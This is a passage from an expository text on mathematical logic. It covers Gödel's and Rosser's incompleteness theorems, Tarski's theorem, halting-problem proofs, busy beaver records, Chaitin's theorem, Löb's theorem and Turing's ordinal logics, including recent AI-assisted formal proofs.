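G ↔ ¬∃x Prf(x, g).

**If T is consistent, T does not prove G.** Suppose T proves G, and let m be the number that encodes the proof. Because Prf represents the proof relation, T proves Prf(m, g), and hence ∃x Prf(x, g). But T also proves G, and hence ¬∃x Prf(x, g). So T is inconsistent.

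Consistency alone does not prevent T from refuting G. Suppose that T is consistent and proves ¬G. Then T proves ∃x Prf(x, g), "there is a proof of G". Since T is consistent, no such proof exists, and T can check this for each number, so it proves ¬Prf(0, g), ¬Prf(1, g), ¬Prf(2, g) and so on. T therefore proves that some number encodes a proof of G, and also proves of each particular number that it does not. This is a defect in T, but it is not a contradiction, just as the false axiom about Goodstein sequences did not produce one.

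Gödel ruled this out by also assuming that T is *ω-consistent*, where ω stands for the sequence of whole numbers. A theory is *ω-inconsistent* if, for some formula A(x), it proves ∃x A(x) and also proves ¬A(0), ¬A(1), ¬A(2) and so on for every number. Otherwise it is ω-consistent. PA with the false Goodstein axiom is ω-inconsistent. If T is ω-consistent, it cannot refute G, so G is *undecidable in T*, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes it.

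Consistency alone is too weak for this step, because a consistent theory can refute its own Gödel sentence. Assume that PA is consistent, let G be its Gödel sentence, and let T′ be PA with ¬G as a new axiom. T′ is consistent, because PA does not prove G. The new axiom is equivalent to "PA proves G", so T′ proves that T′ proves G. T′ also proves that T′ proves ¬G, since ¬G is one of its axioms. T′ therefore proves the false statement that T′ is inconsistent, and hence that T′ proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence G′. Since G′ is equivalent to "T′ does not prove G′", T′ refutes G′.

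A theory like T′ can still describe a mathematical structure, but not the ordinary numbers. Any structure that satisfies the axioms of T′ must contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers, and one of these satisfies the formula for "x is the number of a proof of G".

A shorter argument assumes that T is sound. If T proved G, then G would be true, so T would not prove it. Hence T does not prove G, which means that G is true. The negation of G is therefore false, and T, being sound, does not prove it either. Gödel opened his 1931 paper with this argument, then replaced soundness with the weaker assumption of ω-consistency. Smith explains that many philosophers in Vienna then distrusted the notion of truth, and that Hilbert's followers had doubts about truth in the less elementary parts of mathematics. Neither group could object to ω-consistency, because it only concerns which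 strings of symbols a theory can derive.

### Rosser's sentence

The American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption five years later. Rosser (1936), in *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church*, proved that consistency by itself implies the existence of undecidable sentences. The method is to change the sentence. Let r be the number of a sentence R, and r* the number of its negation. By the diagonal lemma, we can choose R so that T proves

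R ↔ ∀x[Prf(x, r) → ∃z(z < x ∧ Prf(z, r*))].

In words, R is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller number". We assume that T is consistent.

- **T does not prove R.** Suppose it did, with a proof numbered m. None of the numbers 0, 1, …, m − 1 encodes a proof of ¬R, because T is consistent. T can check these numbers one at a time, so it proves that m encodes a proof of R and that no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬R. That refutes R, so T is inconsistent after all.
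- **T does not refute R.** Suppose it did, with a proof of ¬R numbered m. None of the numbers 0, 1, …, m encodes a proof of R, and T can check this too. So T proves that any proof of R has a number greater than m. It also proves that m encodes a proof of ¬R. Any proof of R would therefore have a smaller-numbered proof of ¬R, namely m. T has now proved R, so again it is inconsistent.

Rosser's trick works because it limits the search. To rule out a proof of Gödel's G, T would have to check every number. For Rosser's R, T only has to check the numbers up to m, because the proof of ¬R covers all larger numbers. This requires T to prove two simple facts about each number m, both provable in Q: the numbers below m are exactly 0, 1, …, m − 1, and every number is less than m, equal to m or greater than m.

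### Truth and provability

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski applied the diagonal argument to truth. His theorem, published in 1933, states that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences.

Suppose that a formula True(x) defined arithmetical truth, so that True(x) held of exactly the numbers of true sentences. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence L, with number l, such that Q proves L ↔ ¬True(l). Everything Q proves is true, so L is true if and only if True(l) is false. But True(l) is false if and only if L is not true. So L is true if and only if it is not true, which is impossible, and therefore no such formula exists. The proof adapts the ancient liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself.

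Unlike truth, provability in T is definable, by the formula ∃x Prf(x, y). The set of provable sentences therefore differs from the set of true sentences, whichever formal theory we choose as T. If T is sound, every provable sentence is true, so some true sentence is unprovable. Its negation is false, so T does not prove that either, and T is incomplete.

This argument does not use the Gödel sentence. Gödel gave it in lectures at Princeton in 1934. In a letter that Smith quotes, he called the undefinability of truth "the true reason for the existence of undecidable propositions". The argument assumes soundness, whereas Rosser's proof needs only consistency.

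Although a formula defines provability, no formula represents it in a consistent T. Suppose that P(x) did. By the lemma, T proves C ↔ ¬P(c) for some sentence C with number c. If T proves C, it proves both P(c) and ¬P(c). If T does not prove C, it proves ¬P(c), because P represents provability, and so it proves C. Either case is a contradiction. Since T represents every decidable property, no program can decide which sentences T proves.

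| | Does some formula define it? | Does some formula represent it in a consistent T? |
|---|---|---|
| x is the number of a T-proof of sentence y | yes | yes |
| T proves sentence y | yes | no |
| sentence y is true | no | no |

### What the theorem assumes

With Rosser's improvement, the theorem applies to any theory T that meets three conditions:

- a program can list the axioms of T
- T contains Q, or can translate Q into its own language and prove the translation
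- T is consistent.

Every such T leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor refuted.

The first condition is equivalent to the earlier requirement that a program can recognise an axiom, although it looks weaker. Suppose a program lists the axioms A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Replace each Aₙ with n copies of itself joined by "and". The new axioms prove the same theorems, and a program can recognise them by counting the copies and comparing the repeated sentence with the axiom at that place in the list. The American logician William Craig found this trick.

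The second condition lets the theorem also apply to theories that are not about numbers. For example, set theory can define 0 as the empty set and the successor of x as x ∪ {x}, and then prove the axioms of Q for the sets built this way.

If we drop consistency, the conclusion fails at once, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and is therefore complete.

If we drop the requirement that a program can list the axioms, we can take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. This theory, called *true arithmetic*, is consistent and contains Q. It is also complete, because for every sentence of arithmetic, either the sentence or its negation is true. Gödel's theorem shows that no program can list these axioms, and Tarski's theorem shows that no arithmetical formula can even define them. We cannot use true arithmetic to prove anything, because to check that a line of a proof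 is an axiom, we would already have to know that it is true.

A theory with simple axioms can be complete if it leaves out enough arithmetic. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, is one example. It can express "x is even" but not "x is y times z", so it has no β function to describe lists and cannot represent the proof relation. Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory of multiplication without addition is also complete. Tarski's complete theory of the real numbers has both operations, but no formula in its language picks out the whole numbers.

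Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, gives an example in which Gödel's theorem, Tarski's theorem and the diagonal lemma all fail. The theory is about addition, with one extra function that turns the number of a sentence into the number of its negation. It is complete, and a program can decide which of its sentences are true, so the numbering can use that program. A sentence with number n in an ordinary numbering gets the new number 2n if it is true and 2n + 1 if it is not. The formula "x is even" then defines truth, so Tarski's theorem fails. The diagonal lemma fails for the formula "x is odd", because a fixed point would be a sentence that is true if and only if its number is odd, and so if and only if it is not true. This numbering is impossible for full arithmetic, because a Gödel numbering must be computable and no program can separate the true sentences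 of arithmetic from the false ones. Salehi also proves that, over a small set of basic axioms, suitable versions of the Gödel, Tarski and Rosser theorems and a weak diagonal lemma either all hold or all fail.

### "True but unprovable"

People often describe G as "true but unprovable", which is fair if "unprovable" means "unprovable in T". G, as constructed above with the natural formulas for diag and for proofs, is true if and only if T does not prove it. If T is consistent, T does not prove G, so G is true. Anyone who doubts that T is consistent has the same reason to doubt G.

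G also need not state its own unprovability, although it is commonly described that way. The lemma only guarantees that T proves an equivalence, which can hold between sentences with quite different meanings. Smith gives a case where the description is wrong. Suppose that T is consistent but unsound, and proves some false sentence E. Replace Diag(x, y) with "Diag(x, y) and E". Since T proves E, the new formula still represents diag in T, and the lemma produces a new fixed point of "not provable in T". By the usual argument, T does not prove this sentence, so the sentence would be true if it stated its own unprovability. But it is false, because it includes the false claim E.

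G is unprovable in T but provable in other theories, and thinking that it is beyond all proof is the more serious mistake. T + G, the theory obtained by adding G to T as an axiom, proves G in one line. Unprovability in T also does not make G mysterious, since the argument for its truth is ordinary mathematics that starts from the consistency of T.

The theorem has consequences for actual mathematics. Nearly all of it can be carried out in the standard set theory, ZFC, but if ZFC is consistent, there are arithmetical truths that it does not prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that proving them would take axioms or methods beyond those that mathematicians currently regard as unproblematic.

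Adding G does not complete T. Suppose T is sound. Then G is true, so T + G is also sound, and a program can still list its axioms. The theorem therefore applies again. T + G has more proofs than T, so "provable in T + G" is a different formula from "provable in T", and its fixed point is a new sentence G₂ that T + G neither proves nor refutes. Adding G₂ leads to a G₃, and so on. Even adding all of these sentences is not enough, because a program can generate the whole sequence, so the combined theory has its own Gödel sentence.

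## Deriving unprovable statements from the halting problem

The halting problem gives a second proof of Gödel's first theorem. It is shorter than the proof that uses the diagonal lemma, because the diagonal argument is already part of the proof that no halting test exists.

The programs in this section take no input unless one is mentioned, since any input can be written into a program's text. For each program p there is an arithmetical sentence Halt(p), which states that some number encodes a complete run of p, from its first state to one in which it stops. If p halts, its run is a finite list of states. Each step can be checked in Q, so Q proves Halt(p). If p runs for ever, the sentence ¬Halt(p) is true, but no finite calculation establishes it.

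### From a complete theory to a halting test

Suppose that T is sound and contains Q. If T proved or refuted every sentence of the form Halt(p), a program could decide halting by searching the theorems of T for Halt(p) or ¬Halt(p). One of them would always appear, and it would be true because T is sound. No program can decide halting, so there is some sentence Halt(p) that T neither proves nor refutes. The program p in that sentence must run forever, since T would prove Halt(p) if p halted.

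This argument does not identify p. To find an example, we can use the recursion theorem to write a program that searches for proofs about itself:

```
seek():
    for each proof in T, in order of length:
        if it proves "seek() never halts":
            stop
```

If T proved that `seek` never halts, `seek` would find the proof and stop. Q would then prove that `seek` halts, and T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove "`seek` never halts", and the sentence is true because the search never finds a proof. Like Gödel's G, the sentence is true exactly when T does not prove it. Avigad explains the Gödel sentence along these lines in *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (2005).

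The weakness of Gödel's original argument comes back too: a consistent but unsound T might prove the false sentence "`seek` halts".

### Replacing soundness with consistency

Rosser dealt with this problem by changing the sentence, but we can get the same result by changing the program so that it returns a value whichever proof it finds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* popularised this approach, but Kleene had already published a closely related argument in 1950 as a "symmetric form" of Gödel's theorem.

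```
defy():
    for each proof in T, in order of length:
        if it proves "defy() returns 1":
            return 0
        if it proves "defy() does not return 1":
            return 1
```

This argument assumes only that T is consistent and contains Q. If `defy` finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 0. That is a finite calculation, so T also proves that `defy` returns 0 and therefore does not return 1, which makes T inconsistent. If `defy` finds a proof that it does not return 1, it returns 1, and T proves this too, so T is again inconsistent. Since T is consistent, neither proof exists. `defy` therefore runs for ever, and T neither proves nor disproves "`defy` returns 1".

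Unlike `seek`, `defy` refutes either proof by stopping. Q can verify any run that stops, so a false theorem in either direction produces a contradiction inside T.

The same idea works without a program that refers to itself. What Aaronson calls consistent guessing is an easier task than deciding halting. Given a program p and an input x, the guesser must return 1 if p returns 1 on x, and 0 if p returns 0 on x. If p does anything else, the guesser may return either 0 or 1, but it must always finish. No program can do even this. Suppose `guess(p, x)` did, and let `flip(p)` return 1 − `guess(p, p)`. Since `guess` always finishes, `flip` returns some value v when run on its own text. Then `guess(flip, flip)` must also return v, so `flip` returns 1 − v, which is a contradiction.

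A complete and consistent T containing Q would make a guesser possible. The guesser would search the proofs in T until one proves or refutes "p returns 1 on x". Completeness ensures that the search ends. If p returns 1 or 0 on x, T proves the correct statement, and consistency rules out a proof of the wrong one. Since no guesser exists, no such T exists. *Incompleteness ex machina* (Aaronson, 2018) introduces an essay by Sebastian Oberhoff that proves Gödel's theorems and Rosser's theorem directly in terms of programs.

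### Every listable theory at once

Halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, so the opposite question, whether a program runs forever, is not semi-decidable. This means that no program can list all and only the programs that never halt.

Take any consistent theory T that contains Q and whose theorems a program can list. Whenever T proves ¬Halt(p), the program p runs for ever, since otherwise T would prove Halt(p) as well. Picking out these theorems gives a list of programs that never halt. The list cannot contain every such program, so for some program p the sentence ¬Halt(p) is true and T does not prove it.

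T must miss infinitely many such programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them to the front of the list and have a complete list after all. New axioms can settle any particular case, but no listable set of true axioms settles all of them.

This argument depends on very little about T. T must be able to express the halting sentences, and a program must be able to list its theorems. Its axioms could be about sets, numbers or something else, and its rules of inference could be quite unlike ordinary logic. Gödel's 1931 paper did not have this generality. In a note added to it in 1963, he credited Turing's work with supplying an adequate definition of a formal theory, and wrote that a completely general version of both incompleteness theorems was now possible.

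### A machine that looks for a contradiction in set theory

The bridge also runs from sentences to programs. If a sentence states that every number has some property, and a program can check the property for any given number, then another program can test 0, 1, 2 and so on and halt at the first exception. The sentence is true if and only if that program never halts. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, the reader can find news of a Turing machine with 4,888 states that halts if and only if the conjecture has a counterexample. (A "state" here is one of the internal conditions in the machine's table. All the machines below use one tape and two symbols, and start on a blank tape.)

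"ZFC is consistent" is a sentence of this kind. Let Z be a machine that checks every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds one that ends in a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, Z runs for ever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because this would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

If ZFC is sound, it cannot prove the opposite, that Z halts, because that statement is false. Consistency alone does not rule out such a proof. _Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras_ (2018) explains that in such a case the theory's "natural numbers" would include nonstandard ones, larger than every ordinary number, and a machine could halt according to the theory after a nonstandard number of steps, which nobody could ever observe. The paper also refers to an argument that this is a real possibility for ZFC.

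Several people have built small versions of such machines. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes one with 7,910 states. It tests a combinatorial statement due to the logician Harvey Friedman rather than looking directly for a contradiction. Friedman's proof that the statement is independent has not appeared in print. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Stefan O'Rear reached 1,919 states and then 748 in the same month. Johannes Riebel's bachelor's thesis brought the number down to 745 in 2023, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025.

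Four more records, of 335, 254, 230 and 215 states, followed between 11 and 21 October 2026. The people who set the last three worked with ChatGPT or Claude and published proofs for Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine has a table of only 430 entries, two for each state. It searches ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but this makes no difference here because the two theories prove exactly the same machines to run for ever. PA cannot prove that this machine runs for ever either, since ZF can reproduce any proof in PA.

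### The busy beaver function

In 1962 the Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó defined a function that turns the halting problem into a sequence of numbers. The *busy beaver* number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts. Since there are only finitely many n-state machines, BB(n) is a definite number for every n.

No program computes BB. If one did, we could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. Any number larger than BB(n) would also work, so no computable function stays above BB, and BB eventually overtakes every computable function.

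The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth took more than 40 years longer. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run in less than a second. The hard part was showing that every other five-state machine either halts sooner or never halts. In 2024 an online collaboration finished a proof in Coq that BB(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proof lists 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that a translation of the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, was complete in July 2026. Marcelo Fornet had used Claude to translate all of it except the arguments for two especially awkward machines, which followed within two weeks.

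ZFC cannot do the same at 215 states. Suppose it proved that BB(215) = b for some particular number b. If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine is still running after b steps, and ZFC can prove this by a finite calculation. ZFC could then conclude that the machine never halts, and hence that ZF is consistent. ZFC can also prove Gödel's result that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so it would have proved its own consistency. The second theorem excludes such proofs of any length, including this one, which would be absurdly long because it would have to include b steps of calculation.

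The argument also works for every n above 215, because a machine with at most n states that is still running after BB(n) steps will never halt. It even shows that ZFC cannot prove any upper bound for BB(215). Lower bounds are easier, because ZFC can prove how many steps any halting machine takes.

The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is unknown. The proof for BB(5) uses nothing beyond ZF, so this n is somewhere from 6 to 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20, and that the corresponding number for PA is at most 10.

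Work on BB(6) continues. BusyBeaverWiki noted a clear rise in the number of six-state machines solved in September 2026, much of it due to AI, but a harder group remains. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), reports that a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge found rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean. Each rule compresses many steps into one calculation, similar to those in the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. The rules describe the machines exactly, but it is still unknown whether any of the 11 halts. This is not evidence that ZFC cannot settle these questions, since they may simply be hard.

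### The Riemann machine

A machine can resist every attempt for years and still turn out to be within reach of proof. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, and it controls how evenly the primes are spread. It does not look like a statement that a program could test one number at a time. But Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers: for every n ≥ 1, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

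Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) log Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain rule holds for every positive integer n, so a machine can search for an n that breaks the rule. In 2016 Yedidia built a machine with 5,372 states, based on a different equivalent condition, that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson later reduced the number of states to 744.

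For a time, there were two famous machines, with 744 and 745 states, that nobody had proved from the ZFC axioms to run for ever. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists for the 745-state machine, whereas people just hadn't found one for the 744-state machine.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. In the announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov for an analogous problem about function fields. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces their joint announcement. Hughes (2026), in *Sharp tails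 for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions*, already uses the theorem and points out that several earlier results had assumed it.

So the 744-state machine never halts. The Lean proof doesn't strictly guarantee that ZFC can prove this too, because Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, but number theory of this kind is unlikely to need the extra strength.

If the Riemann hypothesis were false, the machine would halt, and even Q could prove that it halts. A proof that ZFC leaves the hypothesis undecided would therefore show that the hypothesis is true.

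### Chaitin's theorem

In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a different family of unprovable sentences, about how far strings of symbols can be compressed. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(s) of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. At least one string of each length n has no shorter program at all, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits.

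**Theorem.** If T is a consistent formal theory that contains Q, there is a number L such that T does not prove "K(s) > L" for any particular string s.

*Proof.* Consider this program:

```
for each proof in T, in order of length:
    if it proves "K(s) > L" for some string s:
        print s and stop
```

Writing L inside the program takes about log₂ L bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. So we can choose L larger than the length of the whole program. If T proved "K(s) > L" for some s, the program would print the first such s it found, and that s would have a program shorter than L bits. The program's finite run gives a proof of this in Q, so T would also prove K(s) ≤ L and would be inconsistent.

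The argument resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". This phrase has fewer than twenty words, yet it seems to define that number. Replacing "define" with "print" and adding a search for proofs turns the paradox into a theorem.

If the fixed part of the program takes 10,000 bits, then L = 10,020 is large enough, since writing that number in binary takes 14 digits. If we toss a coin 10,100 times and record the results as a string s, there are 2^10,100 possible strings. Fewer than 2^10,021 strings have complexity 10,020 or less, so the chance of getting one of them is below 1 in 2^79. The sentence "K(s) > 10,020" is therefore almost certainly true, but T cannot prove it for this string or any other.

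Gödel carefully constructs one true sentence that T does not prove, whereas here nearly every long string provides one. L depends on the programming language and on how briefly a program can list T's proofs, so it is a poor measure of how much T can prove. The theorem also limits what T can prove about file compression. A self-extracting file that unpacks to s shows that K(s) is at most the file's length. If the file is longer than L bits, T cannot prove that it is the shortest possible.

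## Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The limit on BB(215) depended on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent formal theory T with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T). In outline, the proof uses one part of the first theorem, the statement "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G". Suppose T can prove this statement. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove "T does not prove G". This is equivalent to G, so T would prove G, which a consistent T does not do.

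The hard part is to show that T can prove that statement about itself. Gödel only outlined this step at the end of his 1931 paper. Hilbert and Bernays later gave the first rigorous proof (Saitou and Noguchi 2026, *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*).

### The derivability conditions

Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ", which is ∃x Prf(x, n) with n the Gödel number of φ. Con(T) is then ¬□(0 = 1). The proof needs only three facts about the box, called the *derivability conditions*:

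- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because checking a particular proof is a finite calculation, which T can reproduce. D2 requires T to prove that a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ can be extended to a proof of ψ by adding one line.

D3 is D1 formalised as a theorem of T. For D1, T has to verify a given proof. For D3, T has to prove that this verification would succeed for every possible proof, which requires induction. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, notes that D3 can fail in Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction. PA satisfies all three conditions.

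D1 does not imply that T proves φ → □φ. If T proved G → □G, it would refute G, because it also proves G → ¬□G.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is instead equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. H is true if T proves it and false if T does not. Both possibilities look coherent, so it is hard to guess which is right.

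Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T proves H. His original argument covered only Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general form.

**Löb's theorem.** Let T be a formal theory that satisfies D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Proof.* The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of T.

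1. L → (□L → φ), from the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.
8. L, from line 7, because L is equivalent to □L → φ.
9. □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Henkin's question is now easy. T proves □H → H, so by the theorem T proves H.

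Löb's paper also describes a paradox in ordinary language that uses similar reasoning. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose that B is true. Then A is true, by what B states. We have shown that if B is true, then so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A is. The formal proof replaces truth with provability, which blocks the paradox at line 7. Without the assumption, the argument only shows that if T proves L, then T proves φ.

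### The second incompleteness theorem

Take φ to be 0 = 1. Because T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), and hence to Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

The same proof also contains Gödel's own argument. If φ is 0 = 1, then L is equivalent to ¬□L, so L is a Gödel sentence, G. Line 6, which does not use the assumption, becomes □G → □(0 = 1), or equivalently Con(T) → G. A mailing-list post, *The Derivability Conditions, Again*, gives both arguments and concludes that the proof of Löb's theorem is a natural generalisation of this direct one.

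Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The new theory proves ¬□φ, the formal statement that T does not prove φ. But T + ¬φ is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ, so the new theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

### The reflection principle

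A proof of Con(T) in T would have been poor evidence of T's consistency anyway. The more serious loss is that T cannot prove every instance of its *reflection principle*, the family of sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ. Together, these sentences express the assumption that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, and then the instance adds nothing. For example, PA proves the instance for 0 = 0. It does not prove the instance for 0 = 1, which is Con(PA), or the instance for Goodstein's theorem.

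If we already have a T-proof of φ, we don't need reflection, because the proof itself establishes φ in T. The difficulty is with proofs that nobody has examined. Suppose a program prints a sentence only after finding a T-proof of it. T can prove that every sentence the program will ever print has a T-proof, but it cannot in general conclude that those sentences are true.

If T is sound, then T proves φ whenever it proves □φ. People can establish this from outside T. The reflection principle would allow proofs inside T to use it as an implication, but Löb's theorem rules that out.

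Con(T) provides part of the reflection principle. Suppose that φ states that every number passes some mechanical test, as Goldbach's conjecture does. If T proves φ but some number n fails, T also proves by calculation that n fails, so T is inconsistent. This argument can be formalised in T, so T + Con(T) proves □φ → φ for every φ of this kind. This is roughly what Hilbert wanted from a consistency proof, a guarantee that infinitary methods never give a wrong answer about finite calculations. The guarantee does not extend to statements such as "program p halts", because a consistent theory with a false axiom can prove that a program halts even though it runs for ever.

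### Goodstein's theorem again

Goodstein sequences show the gap between proving that proofs exist and proving what those proofs establish. The argument that the sequences end uses *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinals never end, but every strictly decreasing sequence of them is finite.

At each stage of a Goodstein sequence, replace the current base with ω. Starting from 3 gives this:

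| base | value | ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, written 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals decrease at every step, so the sequence must end. The sequence starting from 4, which is 2² and gives the ordinal ω^ω, also ends, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

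Let E(n) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0". PA can encode the ordinals in these sequences as numbers. For any given n, they all lie below some tower ω^ω^…^ω of fixed height, and PA can prove that no decreasing sequence of the relevant kind below that tower goes on for ever. Taller towers require induction on more complicated formulas, but the proofs follow a pattern. A program can write out a proof of E(n) for any n, and PA can prove that the program always succeeds. (Such a program, with the proof that it succeeds, is called a selector proof.) So PA proves

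∀n □E(n),

"for every n, PA proves that the nth sequence ends". By the result of Kirby and Paris, PA does not prove ∀n E(n).

The missing step is ∀n(□E(n) → E(n)). PA proves this implication for each particular number, because it proves E(0), E(1), E(2) and so on, but it does not prove the general statement. The general statement is an instance of *uniform reflection*, the principle that ∀n(□A(n) → A(n)) for every formula A(x).

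### Adding trust from outside

Anyone who accepts that PA is sound should also accept the reflection principle for PA, and can add it to PA as new axioms to get a stronger theory, T₁. With uniform reflection for PA, one more step completes the proof of Goodstein's theorem. But by Löb's theorem, T₁ does not prove its own reflection principle.

Adding a reflection principle to a theory is safe only if the theory is already trustworthy. The theory T′, which adds the negation of PA's Gödel sentence to PA, is consistent if PA is, yet it proves "T′ proves 0 = 1". The reflection principle for T′ includes the sentence "if T′ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so adding the principle to T′ produces a contradiction.

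We cannot get a consistent theory that proves its own consistency by adding that consistency as an axiom. The recursion theorem lets us write a program that lists the axioms of a theory T*, consisting of T and the one extra sentence "T* is consistent". T* then proves its own consistency in one line, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent.

Turing studied the step-by-step alternative in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. The sequence starts with T₀ = T, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus an axiom stating that Tₙ is consistent. Combining all of these gives a theory T_ω, and the sequence continues with T_ω₊₁ and so on. A summary of the thesis quoted in APICe's *Alan Mathison Turing* raises the question of whether such a sequence is complete, in the sense that every problem has an ordinal whose theory solves it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's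 *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an ordinal logic as a uniform way to associate a formal system with each effective *representation* of an ordinal. The word "representation" matters a great deal because different programs can represent the same ordinal.

Turing proved that every true sentence of the form "every number passes test P" has a proof at stage ω + 1, for a suitable representation. The proof uses the same trick as T*. Let ψ be such a sentence, and let S be the theory whose axioms a program lists as follows. At step n, the program tests the numbers from 0 to n. If they all pass, it adds the axioms of Tₙ. If any fails, it adds the sentence "S is consistent". If ψ were false, S would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. T can prove this implication, so S + Con(S) proves ψ.

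Since ψ is true, no number fails, so S has the same axioms as T_ω, and S + Con(S) is a correct version of stage ω + 1. But this doesn't help anyone find out whether ψ is true, because all the information is in the choice of representation. If ψ is false, the same program lists an inconsistent theory, and telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether ψ is true.

In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman obtained a much stronger result by using uniform reflection instead of consistency. Every true sentence of arithmetic then appears at some stage, again provided that one chooses the right representations. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls the results of Turing's thesis equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing. The reason is that the sequence reaches the truths that T misses only if one chooses the right representations.

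No program can make all of these choices. If a program could list correct representations for all the true sentences ψ, it could also list every program that never halts, which is impossible. Turing attributed the non-mechanical step to intuition. In practice, people have to judge whether they trust the current theory and whether a proposed description represents an ordinal.

The process also never reaches a stage that proves its own consistency. Each stage has axioms that a program can list, so the second theorem applies to it. Combining the stages over every correct representation would not produce a formal theory, because no program can list exactly the correct representations.

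### Provability logic

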